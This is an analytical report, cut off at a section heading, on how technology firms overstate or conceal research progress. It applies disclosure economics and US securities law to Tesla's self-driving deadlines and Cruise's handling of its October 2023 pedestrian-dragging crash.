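# Misreported research progress in self-driving, medicine and computing, and what it implies for AI laboratories

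## Why and how firms misreport research progress

A developer misreports research progress when it gives outsiders a picture of an unfinished technology that its own evidence does not support. It can overstate progress, by presenting research or a product as more advanced than the evidence shows, or conceal evidence, good or bad, that would change outsiders' view of progress. Both have a long record in fields where years pass between the first funding and the first sale, such as self-driving cars, blood testing, new drugs, medical software and computing. They now matter for artificial intelligence too, because AI laboratories report that AI is speeding up their own research, and the laboratories hold most of the data behind those reports.

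### Why outsiders pay for progress they cannot see

A grocery chain's share price depends mostly on sales and profits, which auditors check every year. A firm with an unfinished technology has little of either, so investors value it by estimating the chance that the technology will work. Suppose the firm would be worth $10 billion in today's money if the technology worked and nothing if it failed. If investors put the chance of success at 20%, the firm is worth $2 billion. If an encouraging laboratory result raises their estimate to 30%, the firm's value rises by half to $3 billion, even though it still has nothing to sell.

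*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) defines one piece of news as more favourable than another if it leads investors to expect higher quality, whatever they believed beforehand. In its model of a share market, the price equals the expected return given the news, adjusted for risk, so good news always raises the price. This applies to experimental data as well as sales figures, provided investors believe the data.

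*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the accounting literature, collects several reasons why managers would care about today's share price even though the truth about the technology will come out eventually. The firm may want to issue new shares or pay for an acquisition with its own stock. Managers may leave within ten years, so contracts cannot easily reward them for the firm's value at that point. Some may chase the share price out of habit, because the business press judges them by it. Share-based pay strengthens the motive, and researchers have directly tested its link to misreporting. A start-up without listed shares faces much the same pressure each time it raises money.

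Outsiders struggle to check the firm's claims because they lack expertise as well as access. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers might take a patient four years of medical school to appreciate fully. Grossman also observed that buyers know least about new products, which often have a single seller and therefore no rival product for comparison. Because laboratories are locked, data are confidential and the final test is years away, most investors rely on what the firm chooses to show them.

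### From wrong forecasts to false facts

Claims about progress can gradually diverge from the evidence. Suppose a firm is developing a car battery meant to survive 1,000 charges.

A firm's managers might promise to have a battery on sale in two years and then miss the date. If they believed the promise and had test results that made the date plausible, they were wrong but did not misreport anything. If the firm's engineers had already shown that the date was out of reach, the promise was an overstatement. Outsiders who see only the missed date cannot tell which happened. Repeated missed dates are grounds for suspicion, but establishing what the managers knew usually requires internal documents or testimony. Both honest mistakes and overstatements can lead to vaporware, a product that is announced well before it exists and arrives very late or never.

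A firm can mislead investors through selective reporting without stating anything false. For example, it might test twelve battery cells and publish results only for the three that survived 1,000 charges. Milgrom modelled a version of this in which a seller has many facts, the buyer can absorb only a few, and the seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows how many facts exist and assumes that every missing one is no better than the worst one reported. He is not fooled on average, but he still loses information, because he cannot distinguish a firm whose other nine cells nearly reached 1,000 charges from one whose other nine failed within a week. Real investors are often worse off because they don't know how many cells the firm tested.

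A proxy measure is a quantity that a firm reports in place of the one people care about because it is easier or quicker to measure. The battery firm might report the energy that a coin-sized cell stores per gram, which takes an afternoon to measure, when carmakers want to know how a full pack ages over ten years. Research would be hard to do without proxies. Drug trials use them too, for instance measuring tumour size in place of survival, and call them surrogate endpoints. Misreporting begins when the firm has reason to think that the proxy no longer predicts the real quantity but lets its audience keep assuming that it does.

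In a staged demonstration, a firm arranges or edits what the audience sees so that the technology appears to do something it did not do unaided. For example, a car might roll across a stage, supposedly powered by a new battery but actually powered by an ordinary one under the seat. The presenter can do this without saying anything false. The most extreme form of misreporting is a false statement of present fact, such as announcing that the firm makes 1,000 cells a week when its production line has never run.

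This scale measures how far a claim departs from the evidence, not how much harm it does or whether anyone is guilty. A selective report on a widely prescribed drug can hurt far more people than a lie about a battery. A false statement of fact can be an honest error, and a staged demonstration can be a crime. The word "fraud" belongs only where a court or regulator has found it.

The consequences of concealment also depend on what a firm hides. Hiding failure keeps money coming in for a technology that does not work, and the people who lose are mainly investors and customers. A firm can hide the harm done by a product that works, such as a drug that shrinks tumours but damages hearts, and then patients suffer. Firms also have reasons to hide success, such as keeping a lead over rivals or avoiding the attention of regulators. Outsiders who discount every announcement will correct reasonably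 well for hidden failure, but they will underestimate hidden success even more.

### Why silence should give a firm away

In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a seller who cannot lie will reveal everything, even when no law requires it.

Suppose that a firm's progress is equally likely to be worth 10, 20 or 30. The firm knows the figure and can disclose it or stay silent, but it cannot misstate it, and disclosure costs nothing. Investors begin by valuing a silent firm at the average, 20, so a firm at 30 gains by disclosing. Investors then infer that a silent firm must be at 10 or 20, and value it at 15. Now a firm at 20 also gains by disclosing. Only a firm at 10 stays silent, so investors can infer its figure from its silence.

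| Who investors think stays silent | Value of silence | Who gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at 10, 20 and 30 | 20 | The firm at 30 |
| Firms at 10 and 20 | 15 | The firm at 20 |
| The firm at 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling, and it applies to vague claims as well as to silence. Grossman imagined a seller of boxes that each hold from zero to 100 apples. If the seller promises that a box holds at least six, a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Milgrom called this attitude extreme skepticism, and the seller's best response to it is full disclosure.

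If research firms met these conditions, nobody would need to worry much about concealment. They rarely do.

The no-lying condition is the most fragile. It holds when the buyer can easily verify the claim afterwards, as with the weight of a diamond. It fails when a doctor declares himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, because the claim is too vague to test. In the numerical example, if the firm at 10 can announce 30 without fear of exposure, every firm announces 30. Investors then ignore the announcements and value every firm at 20, and the firm that really is at 30 can't prove it. Dye (1986) acknowledges in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that his results assume managers can make verifiable announcements, whereas many other studies assume that announcements aren't credible without a costly signal. Verrecchia notes that outsiders find it hard to assess the honesty of forward-looking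 information, and much of what a research firm has to disclose is forward-looking.

Grossman did offer a way around this problem. When buyers cannot verify quality, a seller can offer a guarantee against something they can observe. A carmaker, for example, can guarantee against breakdown without explaining how well it built the engine. Shares in a research firm ordinarily come with no such guarantee, so a shareholder cannot return the stock if the battery fails in year eight.

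Unravelling also stalls when some firms have nothing to report. Milgrom noted that buyers in his model can detect any withholding, and he left the alternative unexplored. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One answer, as Verrecchia recounts it, is that investors do not know whether the manager has any news. Suppose that half of all firms have no results yet and are worth 20 on average. These firms have to stay silent, so the firm at 10 can hide among them. There are then three silent firms without results for every one at 10, and investors value a silent firm at 17.5. The firm at 20 still reports its results, but the firm at 10 stays silent and gains 7.5. The firms without results sell for 2.5 less than they are worth on average. If only one firm in ten lacked results,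 investors would value a silent firm at 12.5, and the firm at 10 would gain only 2.5 by hiding. Research makes this kind of hiding easy because experiments often run late, so "no results yet" is often true.

Firms may also stay silent to keep information from rivals. Verrecchia's 1983 model attaches a cost to disclosure, and he considers the loss from revealing proprietary information the most compelling example. Suppose three firms are worth 10, 20 and 30, and disclosure costs a firm 6 because competitors learn from it. If all three stay silent, investors value each at the average, 20. The firm worth 30 would net 24 by disclosing, so it discloses. Investors then value the two silent firms at 15 each. The firm worth 20 would net only 14 by disclosing, so it stays silent, though it would have disclosed if doing so were free. If disclosure cost 12 instead, even the best firm would stay silent,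 because it would net only 18 by disclosing. Trade secrecy is therefore a legitimate reason for silence, but it is also a convenient excuse, because investors who know that strong firms keep secrets cannot treat secrecy as proof of weakness.

Later models show the same broad pattern. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) modelled investors who have private information of their own and still found that the manager discloses only sufficiently favourable news. They also found that more public information can lead managers to disclose more voluntarily, contrary to the usual intuition that it makes disclosure unnecessary.

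Some theoretical models give firms reasons to be honest. Verrecchia's survey covers work in which managers who face the same investors repeatedly tell the truth to protect their reputations. In other models, an announcement is more credible because competitors hear it as well as investors. In practice, firms also volunteer bad news, which a manager who cared only about the current share price would never do. They may do so partly because they fear being sued for withholding it. These incentives are probably weakest in a young firm that needs another round of funding to survive, since it has little reputation to protect and may fail before a damaged reputation could hurt it.

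### Forecast and fact in US law

An investor who sues for securities fraud in the United States must show, among other things, that the firm misstated a material fact or omitted one needed to keep its statement from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. Silence alone is therefore usually lawful unless another rule requires disclosure. The battery firm may say nothing about its nine dead cells, but it risks liability if it announces that all its cells passed.

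The investor must also show scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth. Courts dismiss lawsuits that rest on puffery, which is praise or optimism too vague for an investor to rely on. "The best battery in the world" is puffery, and it fails in court for much the same reason that the ulcer doctor's boast fails in Grossman's theory.

In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts and other forward-looking statements. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78u–5* defines these to include revenue projections, management's plans and objectives for future products, and the assumptions behind either. A firm is not liable for such a statement in a private lawsuit if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It is also not liable if the statement was immaterial, or if the plaintiff cannot prove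 that the person who made or approved it actually knew it was false. Any one of these defences is enough, so the statute's wording can protect a forecast that the speaker did not believe if it came with good warnings, and a reckless forecast even if the warnings were poor.

The hardest statements to classify combine a target with a claim about the present, such as a firm's statement that it is on track to ship in December. Many of the statements in the lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving promises are of this kind. In *Gregory Wochos v. Tesla, Inc* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a shareholder suit over statements that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, made in 2017 about the firm's ability to build 5,000 cars a week. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, read the decision as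 confirming that the safe harbour can cover a goal even when it includes assumptions about present facts, as long as meaningful warnings accompany it.

The protection has gaps that matter for research firms. It covers only companies that file regular reports under the securities laws and certain people who speak or work for them, so a start-up funded by private investors cannot use it. It does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, and a company loses it for three years after certain convictions or antifraud orders. It applies only in private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, can still act on the same statements. But the section imposes no duty to update, so it does not require a listed firm that learns in March that it cannot meet a December date to withdraw that date.

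## Tesla's deadlines for full self-driving, 2013–2026

US law lets a listed company miss one deadline and announce another, and the electric-car maker Tesla has done this for more than a decade. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly used earnings calls, interviews and shareholder meetings to name dates by which Tesla's cars would drive themselves. Tesla has sold customers a software package called Full Self-Driving (FSD), largely on the promise of what it would do later. As of December 2026, FSD still needs a driver who is ready to steer or brake at any moment, although Tesla also runs a small taxi service with no driver in the car.

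### Ten predictions

Musk has made more than thirty dated predictions about self-driving since 2013. The table lists ten, including some that came true. Lead time runs from the month of the statement to the last month the prediction allowed.

| Date | What Musk predicted | Promised for | Lead time (months) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | Teslas will drive 90% of miles themselves | Sep 2016 | 36 | Missed |
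| Oct 2014 | Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, will probably handle 90% of miles, and highways "for sure" | Dec 2015 | 14 | Met for highways in October 2015 |
| Dec 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | Dec 2017 | 24 | Missed |
| Oct 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch of the controls | Dec 2017 | 14 | Missed |
| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | Dec 2020 | 20 | Missed |
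| Jul 2020 | Basic functionality for a car that can drive anywhere unaided | Dec 2020 | 5 | Missed |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | Dec 2023 | 7 | Missed |
| Jan 2025 | A paid, unsupervised taxi service in Austin | Jun 2025 | 5 | Launched on time, with a safety monitor in each car |
| Apr 2025 | Owners can sleep in the car on the way to their destination in many US cities | Dec 2025 | 8 | Missed |
| Jan 2026 | Production of the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, begins | Apr 2026 | 3 | Met, at a "very slow" rate |

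Musk's lead times shrank from usually two or three years for full autonomy in 2015 and 2016 to usually less than a year since 2020. But when a project is on schedule, its lead time falls by twelve months every year. In December 2015, Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years. In December 2026, he told shareholders that he would be "shocked" if the software did not work everywhere in the world in 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Musk* (2026). Over those eleven years, the lead time had fallen only from about 24 months to 12.

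The deadline also slipped during 2026. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) reported that when an analyst asked in April when customers' cars would drive unsupervised, Musk answered, "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter". Six months later, in October, Tesla delayed the date by six months, to the second quarter of 2027.

Musk gave a more cautious date in October 2014, when he thought a driver would be able to fall asleep and wake up at the destination by 2023, nine years later. That date was also too early, but it was much less wrong than the ones he gave over the next few years. By October 2015, he was predicting full autonomy in about three years.

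The predictions that came true were mostly about single events that Tesla could arrange. In June 2025, for example, Musk said that a car would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home on 28 June, and one did. By Musk's account, it drove about 15 miles with nobody aboard. Tesla then reinstalled its supervised software. None of the predictions that came true required a car to handle any road its owner chose. Investors could put some trust in Musk's date for shipping a product, but much less in his claims about what it would do.

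### How the target changed

In 2016 Musk promised a coast-to-coast drive, and anyone could have judged whether it succeeded. In February 2019 he set a looser goal, saying the cars would be "feature complete" that year. He first explained this as a car that could pick its owner up in a car park and complete the journey without an intervention. Two months later he gave separate deadlines, saying that Tesla would have all the features by the end of 2019 and that drivers could stop watching the road by the second quarter of 2020. Meeting only the first deadline would leave Tesla with a driver-assistance system, because drivers would still have to watch the road.

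Tesla also changed the product's name. In October 2020 it released "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" to a small group of drivers, and it now sells the software as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The new name is more accurate, but Tesla now has to call what it originally promised "unsupervised" full self-driving.

Tesla opened its Austin taxi service, Robotaxi, on time by changing what it launched. In January 2025 Musk had promised unsupervised software and cars with no human driver behind the wheel, as Engadget's *Elon Musk says Tesla will launch a robotaxi service in Austin this June* reported. The service opened to invited passengers on 22 June with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat who could press a button to stop the car. The prediction was true only in the narrow sense that nobody sat behind the wheel. Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. One critic told Fortune (2025)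 that Tesla had cared more about meeting Musk's June date than about perfecting the technology.

The October 2026 plan for customers' cars narrowed the goal again. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, described the first step as owners adding their cars to the fleet that Tesla manages. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, pointed out that these cars would drive themselves only where Robotaxi already operates. Musk had set an earlier deadline even for this, saying in January 2025 that owners would be able to add their cars in 2026. On 16 November 2026 he wrote that trials "may" start the following month, according to IBTimes UK's *'Coming Soon'* (2026). He gave no launch date at the shareholder meeting on 3 December, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026).

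There are good reasons to open one zone at a time, and in April 2026 Musk cited bad road markings, complex intersections and weather. But before the Austin launch he had called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere", according to The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). Tesla's supposed advantage over Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was that it would not need to expand city by city the way Waymo had all along.

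### Hardware 3

Tesla could not use a new definition to escape a promise about hardware already in its cars. In October 2016, it released a staged video of a car driving itself and said that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving (FSD). From 2019 it installed a computer known as Hardware 3, and customers paid thousands of dollars for FSD on cars with that computer.

In April 2026 Musk said that cars with Hardware 3 "simply do not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". He blamed memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Bandwidth limits the size of the neural network a car can run in real time, and Hardware 3 has one eighth as much as its successor, Hardware 4. Some owners had been waiting for up to seven years, according to Electrek. *Teslan FSD-ohjelmisto kasvaa ennätysvauhtia* (2026), an article from the Finnish investment site Salkunrakentaja,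 described Tesla's obligation as a promise covering four million cars.

Tesla offered Hardware 3 owners a discount if they traded in their cars for ones with Hardware 4. It also proposed an upgrade that replaces the computer and every camera, which Musk said would require setting up "micro factories" in major cities. In the meantime, owners would get a cut-down version of the newer supervised software. In December a shareholder asked whether Hardware 3 owners could transfer their FSD purchase to a new car and get a discount for waiting. Musk said yes but gave no discount amount, start date or eligibility rules, Teslarati reported in *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). Tesla had ended free transfers on 31 March, weeks before it admitted that the old computer was inadequate.

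The Hardware 3 promise is harder to excuse than a missed date, because it described equipment that the customer was buying that day. Tesla may still have believed it. Nobody knew in 2016 or 2019 how much computing power unsupervised driving would take, and nobody outside Tesla can be sure even now. But Musk added in December that a bug in another company's design on the chip had widened the bandwidth gap from an intended factor of three to a factor of eight. Engineers can measure such a shortfall in a laboratory. If they concluded years earlier that it ruled out unsupervised driving, and Tesla kept selling FSD to Hardware 3 owners without telling them, then Tesla concealed the problem. Musk's explanation did not include when the engineers reached that conclusion.

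### What Tesla had achieved by late 2026

By early December 2026, Tesla was carrying passengers without a safety monitor in the car in eight metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. The service areas ranged from 24 square miles around Tampa to 443 in Austin. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still had a safety driver. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's unwillingness to give California the data the state requires from operators of more autonomous cars.

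The Cybercab, which has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying riders in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). In mid-November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas, 773 of them Cybercabs, while Waymo had 1,321. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautioned that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Tesla also planned to sell "a few" Cybercabs to private buyers in December. Levin quoted Musk in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* as saying that Tesla had not yet finished the software an owner would need to rescue a stuck car.

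Tesla reported 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July 2026 and, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, one million by early September. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), citing Tesla's own safety report, gives a total of 3.1 million by 18 October. In July, when analysts were pressing Tesla about its slow expansion, Elluswamy called the growth "literally exponential". The total increased eightfold over the next three months, which gives his claim some support.

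The mileage figures are hard to compare because they may not all count the same kind of driving. Three days after the period covered by the safety report ended, Lambert gave Tesla's total as nearly 2 million unsupervised miles. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari found it unclear whether that number included supervised driving. On 25 October, the live counter on Tesla's safety page stood at about 3.6 million miles and was rising by roughly 75,000 a day. To reach 10 million by 2 December without supervised miles, the fleet would have had to average almost 170,000 a day. More cars and longer hours could make that possible, but Tesla did not publish the breakdown needed to confirm it.

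Tesla's safety report also lists no injuries caused by a robotaxi and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 0.52 such collisions over the same distance. An equally safe fleet would have about a 59% chance of having none, so their absence is weak evidence. The absence of injuries is much stronger evidence, because Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes. But Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone went to hospital. That exclusion seems fair, provided the estimate for human drivers follows the same rule.

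Miles driven without a safety monitor are also only a proxy for autonomy, because Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car. At least two crashes in Austin happened while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Both cars had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers. Tesla had previously asked the federal road-safety regulator to redact parts of its crash reports as confidential business information.

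Waymo has far more experience than Tesla. Its cars had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026, about seventy times Tesla's October total, and it provides more than 500,000 rides a week. But Tesla is growing faster than Waymo did at the start, since Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles.

Tesla has done much worse against its own targets. In January 2026 it told investors that Robotaxi would reach seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June, but it reached two of them in time. Musk said the same month that he expected to have fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to a half of the United States by the end of the year. In April he spoke of "a dozen or so states". In early December Tesla was operating without safety monitors in two states.

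### Two rulings in December 2025

In December 2025 Tesla won a case about its self-driving claims in a federal appeals court and lost one before a California agency.

| | Investors' lawsuit | California licensing case |
|---|---|---|
| Who brought it | Tesla shareholders | The Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers |
| What it challenged | Statements about when Tesla's cars would be autonomous | The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in marketing |
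| State of mind required | Scienter | Tesla knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the marketing was misleading |
| Result in December 2025 | The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal | The department found the marketing misleading |

The investors filed their suit, *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, in February 2023. A district judge dismissed it in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that Musk's statements were puffery, and the case later went ahead under the name of Oakland County. Investors who sue over forecasts must overcome both the puffery defence and the safe harbour. They must also set out specific facts that point strongly to scienter, and a long list of missed dates does not show what Musk believed when he announced each one. They have to do this before they can demand the company's internal documents, where they would usually find such facts.

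The California department considered what the product's name would lead a buyer to think the car could do when they bought it. A car that needs constant supervision does not fully drive itself, even if it might next year. The department could find the marketing misleading without judging a forecast, establishing what Musk believed or showing that any investor had lost money.

An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's California licences for 30 days. The department first gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and in February 2026 it settled the matter without a suspension after Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of FSD.

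Neither the Ninth Circuit nor the department found fraud. The court did not find that Musk's dates were reasonable, and the department did not need to find that Tesla intended to deceive. The two decisions suggest that a firm runs more legal risk by misdescribing the product it sells now than by making wrong predictions, year after year, about what it will sell next.

### Optimism and incentive

Musk has admitted that his dates are unreliable. "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time," he said in July 2023, and in October 2024 he called himself "a little optimistic with time frames". His habit of naming close dates suggests that he believed many of them, because someone who only wanted to keep investors hopeful could have chosen dates ten years away. Musk also says that Tesla has accepted delays for the sake of safety. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi's slow rollout gets explanation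 from Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he told analysts in July 2026 that injuring even one person would make headlines worldwide and lead regulators to act against the company.

Sincere optimism does not explain why Musk learned so little from being wrong. His dates for general autonomy were always too early. A forecaster who cared mainly about accuracy would have added years after the first few misses, but Musk's timelines got shorter. In January 2021 he told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. By March, it was public that Tesla had told California's motor vehicle department that FSD was not capable of autonomous driving. Both statements could be true, since one was about the end of the year and the other about the existing software, but Tesla gave the regulator a much more sober account than Musk gave investors.

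Tesla's share price gives Musk a strong reason to stay optimistic. According to The Standard, investors have valued the company on the promise that robotaxis and its humanoid robot, Optimus, will one day become its main sources of revenue. In July 2026 the shares traded at more than 166 times forecast earnings. If investors valued Tesla's existing business at a more ordinary 20 times earnings, it would account for only about an eighth of the share price. The rest would depend on products that barely exist yet, though this rough calculation can't show how much depends on robotaxis and how much on robots. FSD subscriptions were bringing in $791 million a year by mid-2026, less than 1% of Tesla's revenue.

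Tesla's executives spoke more cautiously about robotaxis on their July 2026 earnings call, and the shares fell 14.5% the next day. Salkunrakentaja reported that this erased more than $140 billion of market value. Tesla had also announced a 57% fall in operating profit, which could also have caused the drop. Musk owns nearly a fifth of the company, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026), so he lost more than $25 billion on paper.

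Musk probably believed many of his dates and had little reason to examine them closely. Optimism supported the share price and helped sell FSD, while a missed date usually brought him little more than ridicule. None of this shows that he knew a particular date was false when he gave it.

Part of the pay award that shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 depends on meeting milestones. One is 10 million active FSD subscriptions, and Tesla had 1.74 million in the third quarter of 2026. Supervised FSD counts, so Musk could reach this milestone even if no customer's car ever drove unsupervised. Another is a million robotaxis in operation, the number he had predicted for 2020. The fleet had just over 1,300 vehicles in early December 2026, according to the crowd-sourced count that Kothari cites.

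## Cruise and the measurement of driverless progress

Tesla chose its own measures of progress and was reluctant to give regulators data. Companies that tested more highly autonomous cars on California's roads had less choice, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made them report each year how often the self-driving system had disengaged. Outsiders used those reports to rank the companies. Cruise, a San Francisco company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ranked near the top when one of its driverless cars dragged a woman along a street in October 2023.

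### Miles per disengagement

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Journalists and analysts divided each company's autonomous miles by its disengagements and ranked the results. In the 2019 reports, the Chinese company Baidu ranked above Waymo, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement against 13,000. Baidu's figure was based on only six disengagements in roughly 108,000 miles, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles.

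The roads a fleet drives on affect its failure rate even more than luck does. Suppose two fleets run identical software, which fails in one of every 1,000 difficult situations, such as a lorry blocking the lane. One fleet drives in a suburb and meets a difficult situation every ten miles, so it fails once every 10,000 miles on average. The other drives downtown and meets one every mile, so it fails once every 1,000 miles.

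| | Suburban fleet | Downtown fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Difficult situations | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Disengagements | 10 | 100 |
| Miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The suburban fleet looks ten times better, although the cars are equally capable. The downtown company could also raise its score without changing the software. If it reviewed its 100 takeovers and decided that the car would have coped safely in 80 of them, it would report 20 disengagements, with an average of 5,000 miles between them. The definition allowed this because it covered only takeovers that were necessary for safety or because of a failure, and the company itself judged which ones were. A company could also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would improve the score but make testing more dangerous.

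The California DMV described its rule for reporting disengagements inconsistently. It later wrote that companies had been required to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is much broader than the rule's definition of a disengagement. Two companies could therefore read the rule differently and publish figures that nobody could compare. In 2020, Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial service.

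The reports also covered only testing. Once a company had a deployment permit, it didn't have to count disengagements on trips made under it, so the public learned less about the cars just as they began carrying paying passengers. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session would have extended this requirement to deployed cars.

California has replaced the old rule, which was still in force in January 2025. A test driver's takeover now counts only if the driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. The DMV expects this to keep routine takeovers out of the reports. The new count will still depend on where a company drives and how it classifies failures.

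### What "driverless" left out

Driverless cars can still get help from people through remote assistance. When a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it contacts a staff member, who looks through the car's cameras and might identify an object or suggest a way around roadworks. The car normally continues to steer and brake itself. Because the autonomous mode stays on, the request does not count as a disengagement.

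In November 2023, after newspaper reports about its remote staff, Cruise disclosed that its cars requested remote assistance about every four to five miles. Vogt, by then chief executive, said that staff were assisting each car 2–4% of the time. If the cars averaged ten miles an hour, each would have made about two requests an hour, lasting between half a minute and just over a minute each. The figures in Cruise's disengagement report for 2022 had come to about one disengagement every 96,000 miles.

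The two figures are compatible because the first counts requests for advice, many of them precautionary, and the second counts takeovers by safety drivers in test cars. But someone who had read only the second could easily have concluded that Cruise's cars almost never needed a human. "Driverless" turned out to mean only that nobody in the car was driving. The service still needed people to watch over it, and the number of those people affects its cost and how quickly it can grow.

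Remote assistance also differs from remote driving, in which a person controls the car from a distance, as Tesla's staff sometimes do. A remote assistant advises the car rather than driving it, and may not be able to prevent a crash that happens within seconds.

At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said that some of the staff who advise its cars work in the Philippines. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires driverless cars to have a two-way voice link so that emergency crews can reach a remote human operator. The law does not require companies to publish how often their cars request help, which Cruise disclosed only under pressure, so the public still lacks comparable figures.

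### The crash on 2 October 2023

The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's regulator of taxi-like services. At about 9:29 p.m., a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her and stopped. The Nissan's driver fled.

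The Cruise car then moved again. According to Cruise, an engineering consultancy found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and that its software then directed it to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept it from detecting this. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. The software could have moved the car as far as 100 feet, but it stopped early because its wheels were turning at different speeds and it diagnosed a faulty sensor, according to Luu's notes on the law firm's report.

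The car sent a three-second recording to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona within seconds of the collision. One operator there later recalled seeing the car already pulling over. Cruise told the DMV that remote staff gave their first input only after the car had come to its final stop.

Cruise's managers spent most of that night trying to correct news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an online channel that the car had driven on after stopping, apparently with the woman underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 employees, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. Later that day engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused to ground it, citing the cars' overall safety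 record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". It was the first in more than five million miles in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian.

### What Cruise showed and told

Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Its staff planned to play it for officials on 3 October and answer their questions.

| Audience | The full video | The dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Not shown; they saw a clip that ended before the dragging | Not mentioned |
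| Mayor's office | Played twice over a poor connection | Not mentioned |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal safety regulator | Froze during the meeting; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon | Not mentioned in the meeting or in written reports until 3 November |
| DMV and Highway Patrol | Disputed; Cruise uploaded a copy on 13 October | Not mentioned on 3 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Played repeatedly without trouble | Confirmed when officials asked |
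| CPUC | Cruise says it offered to show it, which the CPUC's analyst denies; sent on 19 October | Not mentioned by phone; the written answer on 19 October described the pullover but not the dragging |

The DMV's officials insisted the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting recalled playing the full version, though one agreed with the DMV. An examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Wood had probably played the full video, but that connection trouble had probably kept the officials from seeing the end.

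The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. The public learned of it on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a city politician. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the car had behaved unsafely and partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement.

### Poor communication and deliberate omission

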